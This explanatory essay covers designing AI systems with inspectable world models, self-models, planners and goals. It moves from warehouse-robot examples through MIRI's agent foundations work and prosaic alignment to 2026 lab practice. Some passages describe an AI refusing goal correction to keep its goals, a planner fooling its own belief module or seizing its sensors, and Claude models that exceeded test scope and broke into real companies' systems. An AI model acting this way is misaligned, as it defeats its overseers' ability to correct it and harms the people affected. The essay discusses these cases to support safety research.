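# Designing AI systems so that their parts can be inspected: world models, self-models, planners and goals

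## The parts of an AI system and what it means to inspect them

Inspectable design is an approach to AI safety in which engineers build a system so that people can read what its parts hold and do, and check that reading, before they rely on the system. The four most important parts are a model of the world, a model of the system itself, a planner that chooses between actions, and an objective, or goal, that scores outcomes. These parts and the way they pass information to one another make up the system's architecture.

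Much safety research concentrates on a system's goal and the training meant to instil it. But a system with an acceptable goal can still do harm if its model of the world is wrong, if it misjudges its own abilities, or if its planner exploits either kind of error. Researchers in the agent foundations programme, which looks for a mathematical theory of agents, hold that safety therefore requires designing the whole architecture, while others would put goals and training first and inspect the resulting system.

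### Four parts in one formula

A standard formula from decision theory has room for all four parts:

> a\* = argmax over a of E[U(s′)], with s′ drawn from M(s, a)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The system is in some state s and considers an action a, which may be one movement or an entire plan. The world model, M, takes the state and the action and returns the states s′ that might follow, each with a probability. The objective, U, gives each of these states a number, and E averages the numbers, weighted by probability. The planner, argmax, repeats this calculation for each available action and selects the one with the highest average.

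Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, call the world model "descriptive" and the planner "normative". The world model approximates how things change under different actions, and the planner uses those predictions to pick actions that serve an objective. They warn that failing to separate the two obscures whether a failure began with the world model's dynamics or with the planner's objective or search. They also say a world model must do more than forecast well. Its predictions have to change when the action changes, because a model that predicts the same future for every action can't help the planner choose between them, however realistic that future looks.

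The formula has no separate symbol for the self-model, but parts of it appear in three places. The state s includes facts about the system, such as how much it is carrying. M has to predict what the system's own body or software will do on a given command. The list of candidate actions contains only those the system represents itself as able to take. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) counts the self-model as one of seven components of an agent's world model, covering capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty. It deserves a separate name because an engineer can check a robot's map of a building carefully without ever checking the value the robot uses for its own braking performance.

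For safety, the important thing about the formula is that U applies to s′, the predicted outcome. It never touches the real one.

### A warehouse robot with the right goal

Suppose a robot that carries goods across a warehouse scores 10 points for a fast delivery and 6 for a slow one, and loses 100 points if it hits a person. Suppose also that these scores are exactly what its owners want. The slow route avoids people, so it is worth 6. The fast route crosses an aisle where people work.

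On the fast route the true chance of a collision is 0.2, but the robot's world model estimates it at 0.01. The planner therefore values the route at 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9 and chooses it, although its average value over many trips is 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. The fast route is better than the slow one only if the chance of a collision is below 0.04, so any estimate above that figure, even an inaccurate one, would have led the planner to choose the slow route.

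*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds this point into a definition. It holds the reward fixed and compares two transition models, the true one and the robot's. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies (rules for acting) such that one scores higher under the true model and the other scores higher under the robot's. A model can predict well on average and still reverse the order of two policies in this way. The paper proves that on the set of all policies, including those that vary over time, every pair of models is exploitable unless both give the same ranking of all policies or every policy is equally good under one of them. So a designer cannot expect a usefully imperfect model to avoid every reversal, and can only hope that the reversals are small or involve policies the planner will not consider.

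The same paper proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses a preference, a wrong reward function paired with a correct world model could have reversed it too. For example, a second robot uses the correct collision rate of 0.2 but subtracts only 5 points for hitting someone, so it also values the fast route at 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9. Both robots drive down the aisle. Someone who watches only this choice cannot tell whether to correct a robot's collision rate or its penalty for hitting someone.

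With the map corrected, the robot's world model correctly gives a probability of 0.2 that a person will be in the way. But in its self-model, the brakes avoid 99% of the resulting collisions, when with the heavy load it is carrying they avoid only 50%. The planner therefore computes a collision risk of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 and values the route at 9.8. The true risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which makes the route worth 0. Self-models of real robots can have similar omissions. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid learns a three-dimensional model of its own body that is good enough to guide reaching and to copy a person's movements. The model covers geometry but not physics, so the robot needs external support while it copies whole-body motion.

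The planner can choose badly even when none of its estimates is biased. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 fast routes, each truly worth 5, with a slow route that it drives daily and correctly values at 6. Its estimates for the fast routes are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is the fast route with the largest overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that picking the best-looking option leads to disappointment on average because of the selection itself. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains that when the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the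 exact integral for that maximum, which is about 3.2 for 1,000 draws. The robot therefore chooses a route that it values at about 8.2 but that is worth 5, instead of the slow route worth 6.

A planner that compared fewer routes would have done better. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, the highest-rated of three equally good options looks 0.85 better than it is. With three fast routes, then, the highest-rated one would look worth 5.85 on average, and the robot would take the slow route about 60% of the time. With 1,000 fast routes, it practically never does.

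The planner can be at fault even though the noise is in the estimates. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the search if another planner, with the same model, scoring and computing budget, would have avoided it. A planner that used the Bayesian adjustment proposed by Smith and Winkler would have avoided this one. The adjustment moves each estimate towards the typical value, and moves it further when error accounts for more of the variation. The 1,000 estimates differ by no more than error alone would produce, so this planner would value every fast route at about 5 and choose the slow one. If the routes' true values also varied, with a standard deviation of 1, the fast route with the highest estimate would appear to be worth about 9.6 and actually be worth about 7.3, which would still make it the right choice.

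In the warehouse the planner's mistake loses one point, because all the routes are mediocre and all the errors are the same size. Neither condition holds in general. A learned model is usually worst where it had little data, and *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that the optimiser tends to choose plans in exactly those regions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated by the usual measures, yet the option it recommends delivers nothing, although the predicted result is close to the best that any option could achieve. The model is good where there are data, but optimising moves the decision away from there.

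Planners also fail by missing good plans, and Yin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They changed only the planner in three published world models that plan from images, keeping each model's predictions, scoring and search budget. The published planner drew every small movement independently at random, so the movements partly cancelled out. The replacement drew one decision for each block of movements and held it throughout the block. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures (38% at the 95% confidence limit). On one navigation task, the new planner removed 11 of a model's 13 failures, and swapping in a newer predictor removed 2. People had been using those success rates to judge the world models.

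A correct goal is therefore not enough, but this does not mean that engineers should design each part by hand. An engineer could have typed in the 0.01 in the example. Repairs do not have to be made by hand either. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm exploited a world model that predicted successful grasps when the gripper had missed the cube. Better search could not fix that. The researchers let the planner act, collected its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success in the hardest setting rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. They did not need a legible world model for this, but they did need to look at the failures, and they leave open when the exploitation would return. Retraining on failures is also much less attractive when each failure endangers a person in an aisle.

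### Modules and functions

The discussion so far has treated M, U and the planner as parts one could point to, and sometimes they are. Engineers might build the robot from a table of collision rates, a table of braking performance, a route-search program and a scoring rule. Each of these is a module, a part with a defined boundary and interface to the others. Someone who suspects the map is wrong can open the table, find the 0.01 and change it.

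Or they might train a single neural network on millions of past deliveries to turn camera images into wheel commands. The formula may describe this robot's behaviour just as well, and the robot may drive exactly as if it put the risk at 0.01. But there may be no place in the network that holds that number. Training has spread the world model's function across the weights, which may also serve other functions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) represents an AI's implicit world model as a set of causal equations that track its behaviour, "without making any claims about the AI's actual cognitive architecture". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise defines simulator and planner by what they do, and describes these functions as "neither isolated modules nor mutually exclusive model classes".

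"This system has a world model" can describe how the system was built or how it behaves. An inspector learns where to look only from the first kind of description. Whether people can find and read world models, plans and self-models inside trained networks is an empirical question, and each has its own evidence.

Many real systems combine parts that are easy to inspect with parts that are not. In the systems that Yin and colleagues tested, the planner is a short program, and the world model is a separate network that takes a state and a block of actions and returns a predicted state. This separation let them change one part while keeping the other, and so work out how much each contributed to failures. But the world model is still a mass of learned weights, and separating it from the planner does not make it readable. In agents built on language models, Upreti and colleagues find that the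 pieces of the world model are usually scattered across prompts, model weights, searchable stores of past text, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

Modules have drawbacks too. Chu and colleagues compare training all the parts jointly with training each for its own purpose. Joint training keeps errors from propagating between modules, but it is unstable. Separate training makes the system easier to debug, but the interfaces may not match. In the warehouse, for example, the map might store risk per metre while the planner treats the figure as risk per trip, and each part would still pass its own inspection.

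### Inspectable, stable, context-robust

A part is inspectable if a person or a tool can read what it holds or does and check that the reading is right. A display that shows a collision risk of 0.01 does not make a robot's map inspectable if the planner uses a different number. An inspector needs a way to check the reading, such as changing the number and seeing whether the route changes.

Even a faithful reading of a part shows only what the part contains, which may be wrong about the world. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built two self-models of the same simulated robot arm. Both had explicit joint axes, and only those axes differed. Only measuring where the arm ended up distinguished the models. Their generated images matched the real ones almost equally well, but their predictions of where the end of the arm would be were off by an average of 34.19 mm and 2.49 mm.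 For the same set of targets, a solver could bring both models' predicted arm to within about 0.03 mm of the goal, but when the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other.

A part is stable if the properties that someone checked still hold as the system learns, is retrained or changes itself. Suppose engineers confirm the robot's figure of 0.2, but the robot then updates its map from its own trips and lowers the figure to 0.03. That is below 0.04, so the robot takes the fast route, and the engineers' inspection no longer applies. Chu and colleagues sketch a possible safeguard for a robot that keeps dropping things. The robot revises its estimate of friction, adds a permanent test with five materials, and replays earlier tasks to confirm that its handling of other materials has not worsened.

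Context-robustness means that the checked properties still hold in situations unlike those in which someone checked them. The system itself may not have changed when they fail. The 99% figure for the brakes could be accurate for tests with an empty robot, yet no longer hold at the first heavy load. *Trusta* (2023), which presents a tool for writing safety arguments, works through an example with a similar vehicle. Its argument that the goods will not slide during braking includes the line "Cargo mass is 1kg". An explicit assumption like that is at least easy to monitor. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, asks for more than monitoring. If engineers validated an autonomous vehicle for certain visibility and road conditions, the vehicle has to detect when those conditions lapse and also work out what the change means for safe operation. To do this,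 the warehouse robot would need a scale and a self-model in which braking depends on load.

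## The view that the whole architecture must be designed for safety

Engineers can list most of what might go wrong with a warehouse robot, because it has few parts and a narrow job. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, worry about systems for which nobody could write that list, because they would plan better than their designers and act in situations no designer had imagined. On this view, people could trust such a system only if they understood why its parts would keep working together as intended. The choice of a goal can wait, because a goal affects the world only through the world model, planner and self-model the system uses to pursue it.

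### An architecture that accepts correction

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) specified a cognitive architecture as well as goals. He distinguished getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly ("content"), getting it to learn what is right ("acquisition") and getting it to want to learn ("structure"). He cared most about structure, because he thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content and a well-structured system would help correct those mistakes.

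His example of bad structure is an AI with three goals whose programmers try to remove the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it refuses the change, and only two if it agrees. Refusing therefore serves its current goals better. The same reasoning applies whatever the three goals are, so choosing nicer ones would not help.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to change how the system holds its goals. It should treat them as hypotheses about what is right, so that a programmer's objection counts as evidence. In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action is friendly. It believes that programmers object to 90% of unfriendly actions but to only one friendly action in 10,000. If they object, the probability that the action is unfriendly becomes

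> (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

One objection is enough to reverse a confident belief, but Yudkowsky also saw how this remedy could fail. An AI that treats the programmer's satisfaction as the goal itself, rather than as evidence about the goal, could achieve that goal by rewiring the programmer's brain. Avoiding this problem with the AI's goals requires a world model that represents programmers as people who know something and separates what they know from the signals they send.

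The self-model also matters because an AI that rewrites its own code relies on it. If the self-model omits a safeguard, the AI may delete that safeguard as dead code. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that logs every input with exact timing on fully predictable hardware, so that people can reconstruct any past state of the system. An AI that wanted to hide its intentions would then have to defeat every inspection tool that anyone might later invent. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its lifetime, so he also suggested a subsystem that needs less computing and writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI cannot alter. This works only if the wish to hide something appears in the summaries, in a form that people recognise, before the AI acts on it.

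*Creating Friendly AI* covers only the architecture of goal systems, not that of intelligence in general, as the Alignment Forum's entry on the book points out. Yudkowsky warned that a box labelled "Goal B" in his diagrams need not correspond to any single data structure, so an engineer who followed the design might still not know where to find a goal. According to a commenter in the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, he has also insisted that the book is obsolete. However, the example of the three goals is independent of the rest of the design, and it still shows that a system's response to correction can depend on something other than the content of its goals.

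### Opaque and transparent methods

Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that wants burnt sponges but believes that water burns them, so it puts sponges in water. An owner who wanted wet sponges would see nothing wrong, however many tests he ran. Once the mind learned what water really does to sponges, it would burn them instead.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI, 2013) summarises a common view that testing a black box gives some confidence, and a system that people can read allows further checks. He places neural networks near the opaque end of a spectrum, because their knowledge lies in numerical weights that mean little to a reader. Evolutionary algorithms, which produce designs by random variation and selection, are also near that end. Decision trees are easier to follow, as are Bayesian networks, which record how variables depend on one another. In logical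 systems, programmers usually write out the knowledge as statements with exact meanings. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, as they have for flight control software and pacemakers.

Such a proof covers only the conditions that somebody thought to specify. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to read than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but Muehlhauser was not sure that this would hold for 100,000 of each, since one can at least query the network for the probabilities it assigns to a given variable. A Bayesian network whose nodes match no human concepts may be no clearer than a large neural network. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from a good user interface. Another of his examples was a simulated human brain, which would have been mostly a black box to the neuroscience of 2013 even though every bit of it could be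 searched on a computer.

Given these caveats, a return to rules and logic would not be enough to make an architecture safe. People can't usefully inspect a hundred thousand rules that nobody can follow. They would also need to know what each part is for and why it does that job.

### From the limits of testing to a theory of agents

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment with electronic circuits that became a standard example of what testing can miss. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that kept to the rules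 were hard to explain afterwards.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used the radio to begin their argument for a new research programme. The circuit produced the output the experimenters had asked for, but it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers, and nobody could have learned that from the output alone. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected systems at least as intelligent as humans to find much stranger solutions, with much more at stake. They concluded that even extensive testing would not justify confidence in how such a system would behave outside the tests.

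The example is awkward for them because a formal model of the circuit would probably have left out radio waves too. A theory can miss the same things as a simulation. But an engineer who insisted on knowing why the circuit oscillated would have noticed that nothing in it produced the oscillation.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the limit. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. To be certain from testing alone that an unknown program of length L is safe, one would have to wait as long as the longest time any program of that length takes to print its first 0, among those that ever print one. This wait grows faster than any computable function of L, so no algorithm can compute an upper limit on it for every L.

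The example concerns complete certainty about arbitrary programs, and ordinary tests can still provide evidence about a particular system. Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem would be easy if people could examine the code. That is true of programs whose structure lets a reader see why they never print a 0, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print one, even with full access to its code. So the example supports designing programs to be understood more than it supports inspecting whatever a search finds.

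Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why this particular system should solve it. Researchers can study the problem before the system exists, but they can't yet explain why the system works. Soares and Fallenstein use chess as an analogy. A rule that recognises checkmate defines the aim of the game without specifying how a machine could pursue it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, in an otherwise sophisticated essay, that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

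Claude Shannon described the ideal solution to chess in 1950. Each position leads to several others, one for every legal move, and together they form a tree. Working backwards from finished games, one can label every earlier position as won, lost or drawn with best play. The full tree is far too large to search, so practical programs use shortcuts such as counting pieces. These shortcuts estimate the label that a full search would assign, and an engineer can ask how good the estimate is. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked an equivalent ideal solution.

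Even in chess, the game tree explains only what a piece count estimates, not how accurate the estimate is in a given position. Programmers learned much about its accuracy by playing games. But losing a game of chess does little harm. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that certain insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

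They also put the architecture before the goal, looking first for a design that could be reliably aligned with "some end goal". In the formula for the warehouse robot, the objective U scores whatever the world model M predicts. If U scores only the system's observations, a capable planner may do best by seizing control of its own sensors. So a designer might try to score the world itself, for instance by the amount of diamond in it. The designer can define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms, but the world model may not represent atoms in any recognisable way. Finding them in the model is the problem of ontology identification. The designer can't write down even this simple goal properly without knowing how the world model represents the world. That is probably the best argument for treating the architecture as a whole, because it applies to both good and bad goals.

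Soares and Fallenstein were happy to delegate much of the work on vision or language to future AI systems, since almost any capable system has reasons to get better at those, but they would not trust an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers to design systems that tolerate human error. They did not demand that people first develop a complete theory. If people could build one minimal system whose research they trusted, it could help to design the next.

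The argument so far shows that testing is not enough, but it does not show that theory is needed, because it does not rule out training a system first and then working out what it has learned.

### Four open problems and the parts they concern

Demski and Garrabrant reworked the 2014 agenda around two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials and can alter herself. The formula works for Alexei but raises four problems for Emmy. These problems overlap, but they correspond roughly to the parts of a system.

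Decision theory concerns the planner. The argmax in the formula compares what would happen under each action, as if the choice came from outside the world. If Emmy knows herself well enough to predict her action, she assigns every other action probability zero. The standard calculation of what would follow from an action divides by that action's probability, so for those actions it gives 0/0, which is undefined. Sometimes the agent reaches a bad answer instead of an undefined one. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons about its own code can choose five dollars over ten.

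Emmy's world model cannot be an exact copy of a world that contains her. The true world is therefore not among her hypotheses, so Bayesian learning, which works by ruling out hypotheses, loses many of its guarantees. Her probabilities may be badly calibrated, and she may get causes wrong. She has to use simplified models of things like tables and chairs, and her models at different levels of detail may contradict one another. Demski and Garrabrant connect this problem to transparency, and want world models "made out of understandable parts". Emmy also has to appear in her own world model, so her self-model is part of the same problem.

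Robust delegation means keeping an objective intact as the system changes. Emmy will learn, improve herself or build a successor, and she needs to trust the later version without being able to predict everything it will do. Löb's theorem, a result about what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, makes that trust hard to justify formally. Goodhart's law is another obstacle, because a measure that usually tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimise for it. If Emmy describes her goal slightly wrongly, a more powerful successor will magnify the error.

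Subsystem alignment concerns how the parts fit together. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, fooling the other part may become easier than achieving anything. In the warehouse, this would be a planner that raised its score by lowering the map's collision figure. They do not consider this simple design realistic, but they conclude from it that a design should not depend on its parts remaining equally powerful. An inspector who examined the parts one at a time could miss such a fault, because it lies in their relative strength. Search can also produce learned optimisers, which are parts with aims of their own that nobody designed.

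Demski and Garrabrant worry that current concepts of agency stop making sense once the agent is part of the world, and that developers may have to rely on those concepts anyway. They do not expect real systems to fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and they leave open whether safety requires solving the four problems at all. Humans, they note, have no trouble taking the ten dollars, although nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they do it. A trained system might manage equally well, but its developers would not know why it succeeded or when it would start to fail.

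MIRI's staff say they want to understand the components of agency, such as reasoning, planning and self-modelling, rather than build Emmy. They would not build an open-ended agent until people had a lot of practice with more limited systems.

### The attempt to build on new foundations

In 2017 MIRI began to look for a practical alternative to ordinary machine learning. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) gave reasons that address the gap in the 2014 argument. He thought that a highly capable system built on principles similar to those used at the time "would still be too opaque to align in practice". He also doubted that training a system to achieve a goal would make it pursue that goal. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Both points are partly predictions about what trained networks would be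 like, so evidence from real networks can support or weaken them.

MIRI described the work in outline but kept the technical details private. The researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps. The replacement was to be as broadly applicable, but transparent from the start. They also looked for parts of cognition that could be made very transparent without going back to old-fashioned symbolic AI. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language suited to mathematical reasoning about programs. They did not try to match machine learning's efficiency, and Soares said that their algorithms would not be classifying pictures any time soon.

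At the end of 2019 MIRI still saw "steady progress", though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

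How much this counts against the architecture view depends on why the work failed, which is hard for outsiders to judge because the work was private. A flaw in the theory would count against the view much more than poor execution would, since this was one line of research at an organisation that expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020. The failure suggests that transparent foundations would take a long time to develop, though it does not prove that they are impossible. People who believed in the approach, and who did not require their work to compete with machine learning, had little concrete to show after more than three years, so a developer could hardly count on having such foundations before training the next system.

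The verdict did not cover MIRI's theoretical work, which continued. In 2020, for example, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, which is Emmy's difficulty with her world model. The failure did not make MIRI's leaders any more hopeful about other approaches to alignment, and they could be right about those approaches. The argument that testing is not enough does not depend on whether MIRI could build a replacement, but there is still no working example of the kind of system this view recommends.

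A more modest version of the view requires only a map of the systems that companies already build. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. To assess it, they wanted a description of where the system's knowledge of the world may reside, where its goals come from and how they change, and where planning takes place. They did not think this required fully explaining the network's internals. Such a map would show reviewers which parts of the system to examine, but it would not provide the understanding that Soares and Fallenstein wanted. For example, it might show that planning happens inside the language model without giving any reason to expect good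 plans in untested situations.

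## The view that goals and training come first, with inspection afterwards

Google DeepMind has no blueprint showing where Gemini's goals and plans are. The developers chose a kind of network, a large body of data and ways of scoring results, and training determined the rest. Many safety researchers expect the most capable systems to keep coming from general methods like these. If they are right, a theory of well-built agents may come too late or not apply to those systems. People control what training rewards, so on this view safety work should start there and then examine the trained system.

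### Prosaic alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this position in 2016 under the name "prosaic AI alignment". He used "prosaic" for AI that can replicate human behaviour without any new idea about how intelligence works, probably through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build general AI this way. Learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had already done surprisingly well compared with methods that required someone to understand how thinking works.

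Christiano did not expect such systems to be safe by default. He imagined a company run by a reinforcement learner that maximises profit. The shareholders benefit as long as they control the learner's hardware and reward signal, but such companies might become more powerful than their owners or the police. He knew of no ready-to-use method for making them serve human wishes rather than maximise some easily calculated number.

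He wanted research on this to start at once and argued against waiting until it was clear what advanced AI would look like. Suppose there are several possibilities, each needing entirely different safety work, and the most likely has a probability of one in four. Research aimed at that possibility now has a one in four chance of being useful, so waiting for certainty could make researchers' effort at most four times as productive.

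Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that calling a problem insoluble makes a claim about every possible solution, and that nobody had a nearly rigorous enough argument for that. If the claim were true, it would be well worth proving, because countries would have a strong reason to coordinate on not building such systems.

In a talk it published on using machine learning to address AI risk, MIRI acknowledged that future general systems might have much in common with existing ones. The accompanying agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), covered eight research areas and required solutions to work for systems far more capable than those of the time. A solution that relied on the system failing to think of some strategy would not be good enough.

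### Dewey's assessment of the theoretical programme

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, assessed how much support MIRI's theoretical research deserved. MIRI called this research "highly reliable agent design". Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should worry about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to trust, but he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

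Dewey's main reason was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete description from first principles to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. One such description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. A network that predicts its next input may approximate an ideal predictor, but describing it that way might not help anyone work out how it will fail.

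Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, and Dewey also counted this against it. He recognised that this was imperfect evidence, because MIRI's decision theory had few advocates among philosophers too, yet he thought it was very good philosophy.

He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced systems at about 25%. If the theory matured while little other alignment research took place, he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI in time. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%. He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing size, because few others would do it if it turned out to matter.

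The alternative that most impressed Dewey was training systems to reason as people do, using human demonstrations and feedback on the reasoning itself. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He drew on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of humans to know that they would not approve of being killed. An AI with a roughly correct picture of what people want would ask them questions and not manipulate them, so people could correct its remaining mistakes. Dewey called his own arguments here "pretty loose", and he accepted that learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human.

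Soares replied that he did not expect every bug to cause a disaster. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely just not work, or its developers would see that it was misaligned but be unable to repair it in a reasonable time. He compared such flaws to the way the designers of the C programming language chose, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. This is a difficulty for anyone who plans to train first and inspect afterwards, because the inspection may find a fault too late to change the design.

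Dewey's doubts about applicability have held up well so far. The most capable systems in 2026 are trained networks, and their developers do not build them from a theory of ideal agents. His alternative has fared less well. Developers trained models on vast amounts of human writing, but then put more and more effort into rewarding results, such as code that passes its tests, whether or not a person would endorse the steps that produced them.

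### How end-to-end training blurs the parts

Rewarding results also affects whether a system has separate parts to inspect. End-to-end training uses a single score to adjust everything that contributed to the result. Suppose the warehouse robot's network contains one number that works as the risk of a collision and another that works as the penalty for hitting someone. The network calculates the fast route's value as 10 minus their product. The numbers start at 0.01 and 100, which gives the route a value of 9. But trips on that route score −10 on average, so training has to raise the product from 1 to 20.

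The wrong number cannot be identified from the score alone, because raising the risk to 0.2 would correct the score and so would raising the penalty to 2,000. If each training step multiplies both numbers by the same factor, they end up at about 0.045 and 447. The robot then values the route correctly, but its world model puts the risk at less than a quarter of its true value, because part of what the robot has learned about the aisle is in its objective.

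With other starting values, the numbers might have ended up at 0.4 and 50, whose product is also 20. The risk figure is then too high and the penalty too low. If an engineer moves the robot to an aisle where the true risk is 0.06 and enters that figure, the robot values the fast route at 10 − 0.06 × 50 = 7 and takes it, although the route is really worth 4 and the slow one 6. Correcting the world model has made the robot more dangerous because its objective had adapted to the earlier error.

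Training can also make some of the correction in the planner. It might leave both numbers unchanged and make the network less likely to consider routes through busy aisles. This habit is in effect a preference for keeping people safe, but an inspector who looked for the robot's goals in its scoring rule would not find it. Information about the goal can therefore end up in the world model, the planner and the objective, with nothing separating it from the other information in them.

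Developers can limit the blurring by testing the world model separately. If training also checks the robot's predictions against how often collisions occur, the predicted risk has to settle near 0.2. But developers have to decide in advance which quantities to check, and a large network has many that nobody has named.

MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in 2019, shows why designers might not try to make a system's world model inspectable. It looks ahead with a hand-written search procedure, but it learned its own model of each game. DeepMind trained that model only to predict quantities the search uses, such as who is likely to win and which move is best, so nothing required the model's internal state to resemble a board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program, at chess, shogi and Go, even though DeepMind had given AlphaZero the rules of those games.

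A division designed by hand can perform worse than a learned one because its interfaces carry only the information the designer thought to include. The robot's map might send the planner one collision risk for each aisle. A network could learn to pass on whether a worker has noticed the robot, or is walking backwards with a trolley, if that improved deliveries. A large enough network could in principle also learn the designer's division, if that were the best one. The main advantage of designing the division by hand is that a sensible one reduces how much the system has to learn from data. This matters less as data become plentiful, but collisions with people should be too rare to provide much data.

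### How laboratories work in 2026

The leading laboratories mostly train first and inspect afterwards. They start by writing down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which covers, for example, whose instructions take priority. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Both companies use these documents in training. The documents describe conduct and character, and training determines the internal structure that produces them.

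Behavioural tests come next, and they can be accurate but still miss things that matter. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai*, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it could predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate could still occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handled a billion messages daily.

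Tests by outsiders have also revealed serious problems. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards used in general releases, so the runs are better evidence of how the model itself behaves than of what the public would have encountered.

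In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As with the warehouse robot, it is unclear from the action alone whether the fault lay in the goal or in the picture of the world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more cases. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company then scanned about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Inspection on that scale would have been impossible without AI, but it took place after the break-ins.

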